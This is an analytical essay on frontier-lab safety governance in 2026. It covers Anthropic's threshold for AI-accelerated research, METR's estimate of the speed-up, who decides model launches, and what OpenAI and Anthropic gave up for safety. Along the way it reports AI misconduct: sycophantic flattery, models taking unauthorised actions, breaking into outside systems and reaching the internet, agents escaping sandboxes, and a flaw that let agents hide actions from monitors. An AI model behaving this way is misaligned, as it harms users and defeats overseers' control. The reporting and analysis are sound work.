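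The second change may make the public document more accurate. The first is more worrying, because Anthropic expects powerful AI to arrive before one of the defences it had considered. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had a reason to stop if a required safeguard was not ready in time, but now it can edit the roadmap when it cannot reach a goal in time. It is better for Anthropic to be open about this than to stay silent, but nothing in the roadmap slows model development to match the safeguards.

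### A threshold for the speed of research

A lab can also loosen a rule without rewriting it, by deciding that the event that triggers it has not happened. The best-documented case involves the threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for AI that accelerates AI research.

The danger is that better models do more of the work of building the next ones, which then arrive sooner and do even more. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI) once it needs little or no human help. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez points out that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor. By the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development, but it has not promised to stop there.

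*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two parts of the definition in the July 2026 policy. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to the research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as an updated threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz observes that short statements had given way to more specific ones across the policy's risk thresholds. Specific wording is easier for outsiders to check, but a company also has more conditions it can argue it has not met.

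In August Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not believe that AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its models now got close to full marks on the research tasks it had used to measure them.

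Over the next three months, the company's own figures moved closer to the threshold. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. In the first week of November, it told investors in its share-sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What METR found

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic was right about the risk but wrong in August about whether its models had crossed its own threshold.

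The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains the estimate that made headlines. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, to compare how fast successive Claude models' scores rose before and after October 2025. Mowshowitz quotes METR's finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

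METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Someone who could test only released models would have found less acceleration and could not have known that the threshold was close.

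The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

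METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR relied mostly on confidential evidence, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

### Does 1.9 count as two?

Treating METR's interval as a probability distribution around 1.9 gives a roughly 40% chance that the true ratio is two or more. On that number alone, one could reasonably conclude either that the threshold was crossed or that it was not. The decision is harder still because METR did not measure quite what the policy's threshold describes.

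Some of the differences favour Anthropic. The policy compares today's progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a faster baseline would make the ratio smaller. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, but the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate the real improvement.

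By contrast, the word "expect" makes the first condition easier to meet, because Anthropic need only expect a doubling, even if it has not yet observed one. A company that measures 1.7, sees better models in training and finds no obvious obstacle ahead would struggle to deny that it expects two. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

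Anthropic's denial in August may also have relied on a different comparison from the one in the policy. As Benzinga paraphrased it, the company compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while the policy compares it with the past. METR's numbers show how the two results can differ. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. Progress would then have almost doubled, but AI would have multiplied it by only about 1.6. The second part of the policy's definition requires only that a doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, so the comparison with the past is probably the one that counts.

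Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the confidential version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also explains that the threshold is higher than it sounds, because a model's capabilities depend both on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the lab uses that power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, the lab needs three units a year from efficiency, three times as many as before. Cotra estimates the necessary increase at about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

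Finding those efficiencies takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so tripling the output takes nine times the work. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

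Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well, but the estimates came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, used a more reliable figure, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He concluded in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the code was as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed. If Cotra's model is roughly right, only doubling researchers' output would leave overall progress well short of the threshold. A lab can therefore honestly report that its staff work several times faster and that it has not crossed the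 threshold.

### Anthropic's answer

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

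He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its speed, where it stands under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. METR's estimate is so close to two that either the baseline period or the expected rate of progress could decide the answer, so Anthropic would have to state both to settle the matter.

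Anthropic appears to have acted in good faith. It invited METR in before the speed of its progress became a public issue, gave it data that it could have kept private, and warned investors about the threshold days before METR published. The problem seems to be more ordinary. Anthropic itself wrote the definition, collected most of the measurements and decided in August that the answer was no, when well-informed outsiders thought yes was plausible. By then it had already removed the harsh penalty that, in Karnofsky's account, had made honest measurement so difficult. One borderline case can't refute his argument, but softening the rule did not settle who decides when the answer is in doubt.

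Because of the February 2026 change to its policy, Anthropic could keep training its next model while it worked out whether it had crossed the threshold. Under the 2023 pledge, if it had accepted that it was over the threshold, it would have had to show that the required safeguards were ready or stop training, about two weeks before its shares began trading. It is uncertain whether Anthropic would have complied, and because the older thresholds were worded differently, it might have found that none of them applied.

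## Who prevails when safety staff and the launch date disagree?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's published rules don't identify who makes that decision. Staff who test models for danger can recommend waiting, but none of the three companies' published rules clearly lets them block a release that company leaders want.

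### Who has the power to stop a release

The table shows the formal position in spring 2026. The details for OpenAI come from the April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The other details come from the Future of Life Institute's index.

| Lab | Who assesses the danger | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
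|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The board |
| Anthropic | The responsible scaling officer, who also has to approve | The chief executive | Unclear; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision promptly |
| Google DeepMind | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated |
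| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | The chief AI officer | Not stated |

OpenAI describes its process in the most detail. Staff send automated test results to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold or needs closer study. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also judges the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive can accept or reject the advice. He can also decide without it, because the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for a year at a time and choose its chair.

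The index recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the group. That power has some merit, because a group that would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product might delay releases too often. The rule against filibusters also lets leaders act at once in an emergency. But it would let them skip the group because a launch is close, and people who need the chief executive to reappoint them may hesitate to oppose him twice. The board can overturn his decision if it hears of the dispute in time.

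At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer approves releases based on a risk assessment, and the chief executive then makes the "ultimate determination" of whether that assessment is adequate. The officer therefore probably couldn't delay a release for long if the chief executive wanted to go ahead. If Anthropic wants to release a model largely because it adds little to the danger that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve. This extra check is sensible because the company benefits from accepting that argument.

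Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who decides how to respond to a dangerous capability. An earlier version named bodies that could approve the response, including the company's AGI Safety Council. The April 2026 version leaves the decision to an unidentified "governance function". The index's reviewers concluded that it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google may well have clear rules that it keeps private, but if a specialist there objected to a launch and was overruled, outsiders would not know who had made the decision.

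A safety specialist's influence also depends on who her boss is. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company placed its safety department under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety engineers a say in launch decisions much earlier, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. He may be right, since it is easier to fix a model in training than to stop a finished one. But the vice-president is also responsible for producing models, so she could settle a dispute between safety and production without it reaching anyone else.

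The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, that July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google's Bard

Google released Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, in March 2023, before any of these frameworks existed. The New York Times reported in April that two employees who reviewed AI products had recommended blocking the launch that March because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Bloomberg reported that colleagues who tried Bard had received advice on scuba diving that could have led to serious injury or death.

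The case for releasing Bard was mainly that the launch would be limited and experimental. The New York Times reported that the director of the reviewers' group edited their report, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. She told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should launch, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks they had missed. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers. Google then opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain through a waiting list.

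The senior leaders may have had a sound reason to proceed, because a waiting list limits the harm a chatbot can do. They could have respected the two reviewers' expertise and still disagreed, provided they saw the recommendation as the reviewers wrote it and someone answered it with evidence about the hazard. If the New York Times' account is right, the leaders may have decided without knowing that their own specialists wanted to stop.

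### The GPT-4o update

In an unusually frank account, OpenAI acknowledged that it overruled its experts when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' impression, and a week after the launch it called that the wrong decision.

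The Safety Advisory Group's formal duties would not have helped much here, because the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had published ten days earlier tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A chatbot's tone is not among them. The published rules about who decides therefore cover only the most serious risks, and ordinary product managers may settle many disputes about a model's behaviour.

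Delaying the launch by a week or two would have done users little harm, since they already had the previous version and would only have waited longer for the improvements. The testers could have used that time to work out what was bothering them and devise a test for it. OpenAI later promised to block launches based on such qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. That comes close to deferring to expertise, although the company still decides which signals are strong enough.

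### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that executives had overruled some employees who asked for more time to improve the model.

The report is good evidence that OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2, but poor evidence about safety. The employees reportedly wanted a better model, which could mean one that writes better code. The report doesn't identify them as safety specialists or describe any test that the model failed. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months, and that the code red had helped but wasn't why the model was coming out that week.

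Executives have no special reason to defer to an engineer who wants to polish a product. They would have had one only if someone who understood a particular hazard had asked for the delay, and they would then have owed that person an answer. The case still shows that OpenAI's leaders were prepared to overrule staff who wanted more time when a rival had just moved ahead.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns (Associated Press, 2026). The new version was more persistent than its predecessor in completing tasks, but also more prone to taking unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, who had taken over as head of safety systems after Heidecke left, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

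The researchers' concerns and the test results agreed, so the company did not have to choose between them as it had with GPT-4o. The framework gave the decision to Altman or someone he had named, though Jain explained it publicly. The model stayed unreleased. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company has since published system cards for a later model, GPT-6.2, that describe tests of whether the model bypasses explicit refusals of permission, attacks systems outside its task or misleads users about obstacles.

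Outside scientists mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

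GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of safety staff prevailing over a launch, but OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. The day after the announcement, AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and the industry was under pressure to answer for how its models could be abused. Holding the model back that week may also have made commercial sense, so it's hard to tell how much the researchers' judgement alone influenced the decision.

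The case also didn't test OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o to stop a launch based on its experts' impressions even when the numbers looked good, because this time the numbers looked bad. If OpenAI fully deferred to expertise, the researchers could have held the model even if Altman had wanted to release it, but the company's rules don't give them that power.

### Why vague unease loses to a clean number

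Executives will usually trust a favourable test on thousands of users over a tester's remark that "it feels off". Anyone can read the test result, compare it with last month's and cite it if the decision turns out badly. The tester hasn't said what might go wrong, how likely it is or how long it would take to find out. What the company loses by waiting is also much clearer than what it gains, so the tester ends up having to prove that the model is unsafe. Roger Boisjoly said the burden of proof was reversed in the same way on the night before the Challenger launch.

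But a precise number can be nearly useless as evidence about a flaw it wasn't designed to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious flaw that the automated tests miss, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 25%. A favourable A/B test result should lower that figure only if flawed updates tend to do worse with users, and a model that flatters people may well do better. In the GPT-4o case, users probably liked the update partly because of the trait that bothered the testers, so the favourable result gave little reason to dismiss the testers' concern.

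OpenAI acknowledges a more general version of this problem in *How we measure alignment*. It can't test a model in every situation the model might meet, so it relies on tests in more limited settings, which models increasingly recognise as tests. OpenAI found that models that tended to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they think someone is checking. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. The scores are therefore useful for ranking models, but they can overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave.

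OpenAI also warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If so, a good score becomes weaker evidence with each new generation unless the lab keeps improving the test. An experienced tester's impression should count for relatively more, at least until someone builds a better test.

There is a good argument against simply obeying the testers, though. In the invented example, three out of four uneasy feelings were false alarms. A lab with dozens of testers would find someone uneasy about almost every model, and if each of them could stop a launch indefinitely, the lab would release nothing or would soon start choosing less critical testers. A fairer rule would give an uneasy tester a fixed period, perhaps a week, to turn the feeling into a claim that others can check. The launch would then go ahead unless the tester had found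 a problem or could show why more time was likely to help.

Such a rule would suit a chatbot update better than a model that might help someone build a weapon. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, but that couldn't undo the harm to people who had taken its advice. A lab can't withdraw instructions for a weapon once someone has them, so even a one-in-four chance that safety staff are right would justify delaying such a model much longer.

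### What Jacob Coxon did and didn't see

Outsiders rarely see these disputes, so they depend on what employees tell them. The best-known witness is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

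Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, though employees receive their first shares after six. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he believes what he says. He still has shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, but that is a weak reason to doubt him because he criticised both companies.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure, but did not call it fake.

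Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a researcher who left Anthropic over fears of "uncontrolled" AI. He had moved there because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, but he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

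Coxon's testimony slightly favours Anthropic, because he is a critic with every reason to mention a suppressed warning, and he said he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety. But he had been there for only four months, and he trained models rather than deciding whether they were safe to release, so he might not have heard of a dispute. His prediction that competition will force compromises is an argument about incentives, and his having worked there doesn't strengthen it.

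### What serving staff say

"It's what we've all been saying," one of Coxon's Anthropic colleagues wrote about his message in a group chat, according to Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. Another thought it was good that he had taken the chat public. By then, some workers at the leading labs were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed.

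Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing more capable models, added that more senior staff tend to be more worried, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*.

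Hubinger's statement is in one respect more useful evidence than a resignation, because he still works at the company and knows the state of the research better than almost anyone. An organisation that silenced its experts would be unlikely to let him describe that research so bluntly two months before it sold shares to the public. But he was describing an unsolved problem, and he didn't claim that anyone had overruled him about a model.

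Almost 1,400 employees of technology companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026. They asked the US government for stricter rules and a slower pace until developers can make new models safer. People who sign such a letter while still employed have more to lose than people who have left. But the signatories were self-selected, and the count doesn't show how many of their colleagues read the letter and disagreed. They also asked the government to slow every company down, which an employee could want even if she believed her own employer listened to its safety staff.

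The companies' replies are mostly general, and none addresses what would happen if a specialist objected to a particular launch. In response to Coxon, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks and was developing its models with extensive safeguards, Euro.cz reports. Altman told OpenAI's employees that week that he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had recognised safety standards. Two people told Isaac and Conger that the labs feared breaking competition law if they agreed to pause together.

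### Dissent at Anthropic

Former employees describe Anthropic as less open than Hubinger's frankness suggests. A Bloomberg opinion columnist, whose article Mint republished in November 2026, wrote that several had told her staff feel they can't question the company line. According to her, that line is that AI could wipe out humanity, so Anthropic must race to build the most powerful systems itself to set an example.

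Both accounts may be accurate. Hubinger voiced alarm about AI while crediting his employer with doing its best, and both views are compatible with the company line. It might be harder for someone to argue inside Anthropic that the race itself is a mistake. Colleagues will probably take a request to delay a launch seriously if they hear "this model may be dangerous", but if they hear "we should let OpenAI get ahead", the objector may find herself arguing against the company's reason for existing.

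Growth could make this worse. Most of Anthropic's early recruits came from the AI safety community, but three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting safety at the centre and wants companies to compete on safety. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler has not seen Anthropic's decisions from the inside, so his remark is mainly evidence of how far its reputation has fallen among some former allies.

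Five sources can't represent 5,000 employees, and none of these three accounts of the mood at Anthropic describes a specific case with a named model, a warning and a person who rejected the warning. The Bard and GPT-4o cases include most or all of those details, so they are stronger evidence even though they are older.

The index offers a little more evidence on what happens to people who object, which is a better guide than the general mood. Of its nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. They cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. Some of these are disputed allegations, and several have nothing to do with a model launch, but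 a tester deciding whether to speak up will have heard of them.

### Which disputes become public

El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* counts twelve people who left OpenAI or Anthropic with a public warning between 2021 and September 2026. Ten left OpenAI, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead its Superalignment team, and two left Anthropic. The list can't show how common such views were at either lab, because satisfied employees stay and say nothing, and because OpenAI is older and has employed many people over those years. It also mixes very different complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most but gave no examples.

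A similar bias affects which disputes become public, because a tester whose warning the company heeded has little reason to call a journalist. For example, safety staff might object to 30 launches, with executives giving way on 20 and overruling them on ten. If half of the overruled objections leak, but only one of the 20 successful ones does, the public will hear of six disputes, five of which the safety staff lost. Outsiders would conclude that executives usually win, even though they gave way in two-thirds of the disputes.

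The record is also skewed toward launches that went badly. OpenAI wrote about its testers' unease with the GPT-4o update because the update went wrong. If testers had felt the same about earlier updates that turned out well, the company would have had no reason to mention it.

Other biases hide disputes that safety staff lost. Employees with unvested shares have a strong financial reason to stay quiet, and Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. Some departing staff sign agreements not to criticise their employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign one so that he could speak. Others leave without citing safety, as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did that year, and outsiders can only guess whether it was a reason. Companies also have good reason to publicise cases in which they listened to safety staff, such as GPT-6.1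 Astra.

These biases have opposite effects of unknown size, so the four cases can't show how often safety staff prevail. They do show that executives at two leading labs went ahead despite specialists' doubts, and that one of those labs later held back a model when tests confirmed its researchers' concerns.

OpenAI could provide much better evidence, because its framework requires it to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can already ask for a summary of the group's recommendation on a model, with limits for highly sensitive information. If OpenAI also published how many releases the group advised against each year, and how many of those went ahead on schedule, outsiders would no longer have to rely on resignations and leaks.

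## What have labs given up for safety?

Outsiders rarely know how much a lab's leaders expected to lose by slowing down for safety, but they can look at what the lab gave up, for how long, and how much choice it had.

The table lists the main things OpenAI and Anthropic gave up, or promised to give up, for safety between July 2023 and November 2026. It omits two others, Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract and OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

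| When | Lab | What it gave up | For how long | What prompted it | Did the company choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20% of the computing power it had secured, for its Superalignment team | Promised over four years; the team lasted ten months | Worry about controlling AI cleverer than people | It chose to promise, but reportedly didn't deliver |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | General sale of its Mythos-class models | About four months | The models' skill at hacking | Yes |
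| Continuing in 2026 | Anthropic | Business from biologists whose harmless requests its filters block | No end date | Trials in which models seemed to help with biological weapons | Yes |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Sales of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | At least a week | A government order | No |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Training of models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking skill | Yes, after an accident |
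| August 2026 | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude models had entered outside systems during tests | Yes, after accidents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet | Yes, after an accident |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | An earlier start on its next model, and general release of new ones | At least six weeks for training; no date for releases | No specific incident, according to Anthropic | Yes |

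### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to getting that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

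OpenAI's promise was vaguer than the 20% figure suggests. The company didn't say how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 or how much the team would get each year, so it could have argued in 2024 that it still had three years to deliver. The promise would also have become easier to keep as OpenAI's computing power grew. If a lab's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of its total by 2026.

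A shortage of chips probably explains why the team went without them, but it is a poor excuse. The promise mattered because chips were scarce, and OpenAI's leaders knew that other teams would want them. If Fortune's sources are right, the leaders favored those teams in the conflict that the promise was supposed to settle.

### Four months without a general release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at finding security flaws and combining them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #164*. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* reports that a few dozen organisations were testing it in May.

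In an October reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at about four months. He wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

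That estimate is the company's own, and Amodei gave it while defending Anthropic's record. Anthropic also lost less than it would have by halting sales completely, because it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone in April and customers still had something new to buy.

Anthropic may have had other reasons to limit access. It was short of computing power by the third quarter, and a few dozen customers need far less of it than the whole market. But nobody has shown that the shortage had already begun in April, and Anthropic could have raised the price instead. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. Mint's columnist thought the model's power would help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration.

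The danger seems to have been real enough for OpenAI to limit the release of its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, the same month, although Mowshowitz considered that model less capable than Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's critical blog post, reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite Anthropic's restriction.

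Even with these doubts, Mythos is one of the stronger cases in the table. Anthropic had a finished model that customers wanted, kept most of them waiting for months and released it only after improving the safeguards. It probably expected the delay to reduce sales, even if it hoped to benefit in other ways.

Amodei's reply to Calvin also describes an ongoing sacrifice. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block many harmless requests from scientists because they are strict enough to catch almost all dangerous ones. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser ones. Fear of lawsuits could explain part of this caution, but Anthropic's rivals face much the same legal risk and, if he is right, have chosen to block less.

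### Sales that the government stopped

In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's refusals. On the seventh day of the shutdown, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that it was slightly more likely than not to last beyond 1 July. Both models later went back on sale.

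The shutdown cost Anthropic revenue, but it can't count as something Anthropic gave up for safety, because the company didn't choose it. When officials called Amodei before the order, they complained that he didn't take the problem seriously enough, and he tried to explain why he saw no need to withdraw the model.

The episode isn't good evidence that Anthropic neglected safety, either. Mowshowitz reports that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix faulty code, and that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily find the same weaknesses Fable found in the demonstration. If so, Amodei had a reasonable technical argument for leaving the model on sale, though he also had a large financial interest in making that argument.

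### Pauses that followed accidents

On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold beyond those two weeks. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

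OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and to monitor what its models did. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, and many Astra jobs were still waiting to move on 19 August.

Under the new monitoring, if an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the staff responsible are now also expected to pause its work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

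Despite the repairs, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet about three weeks after the largest run restarted. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

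During the second pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

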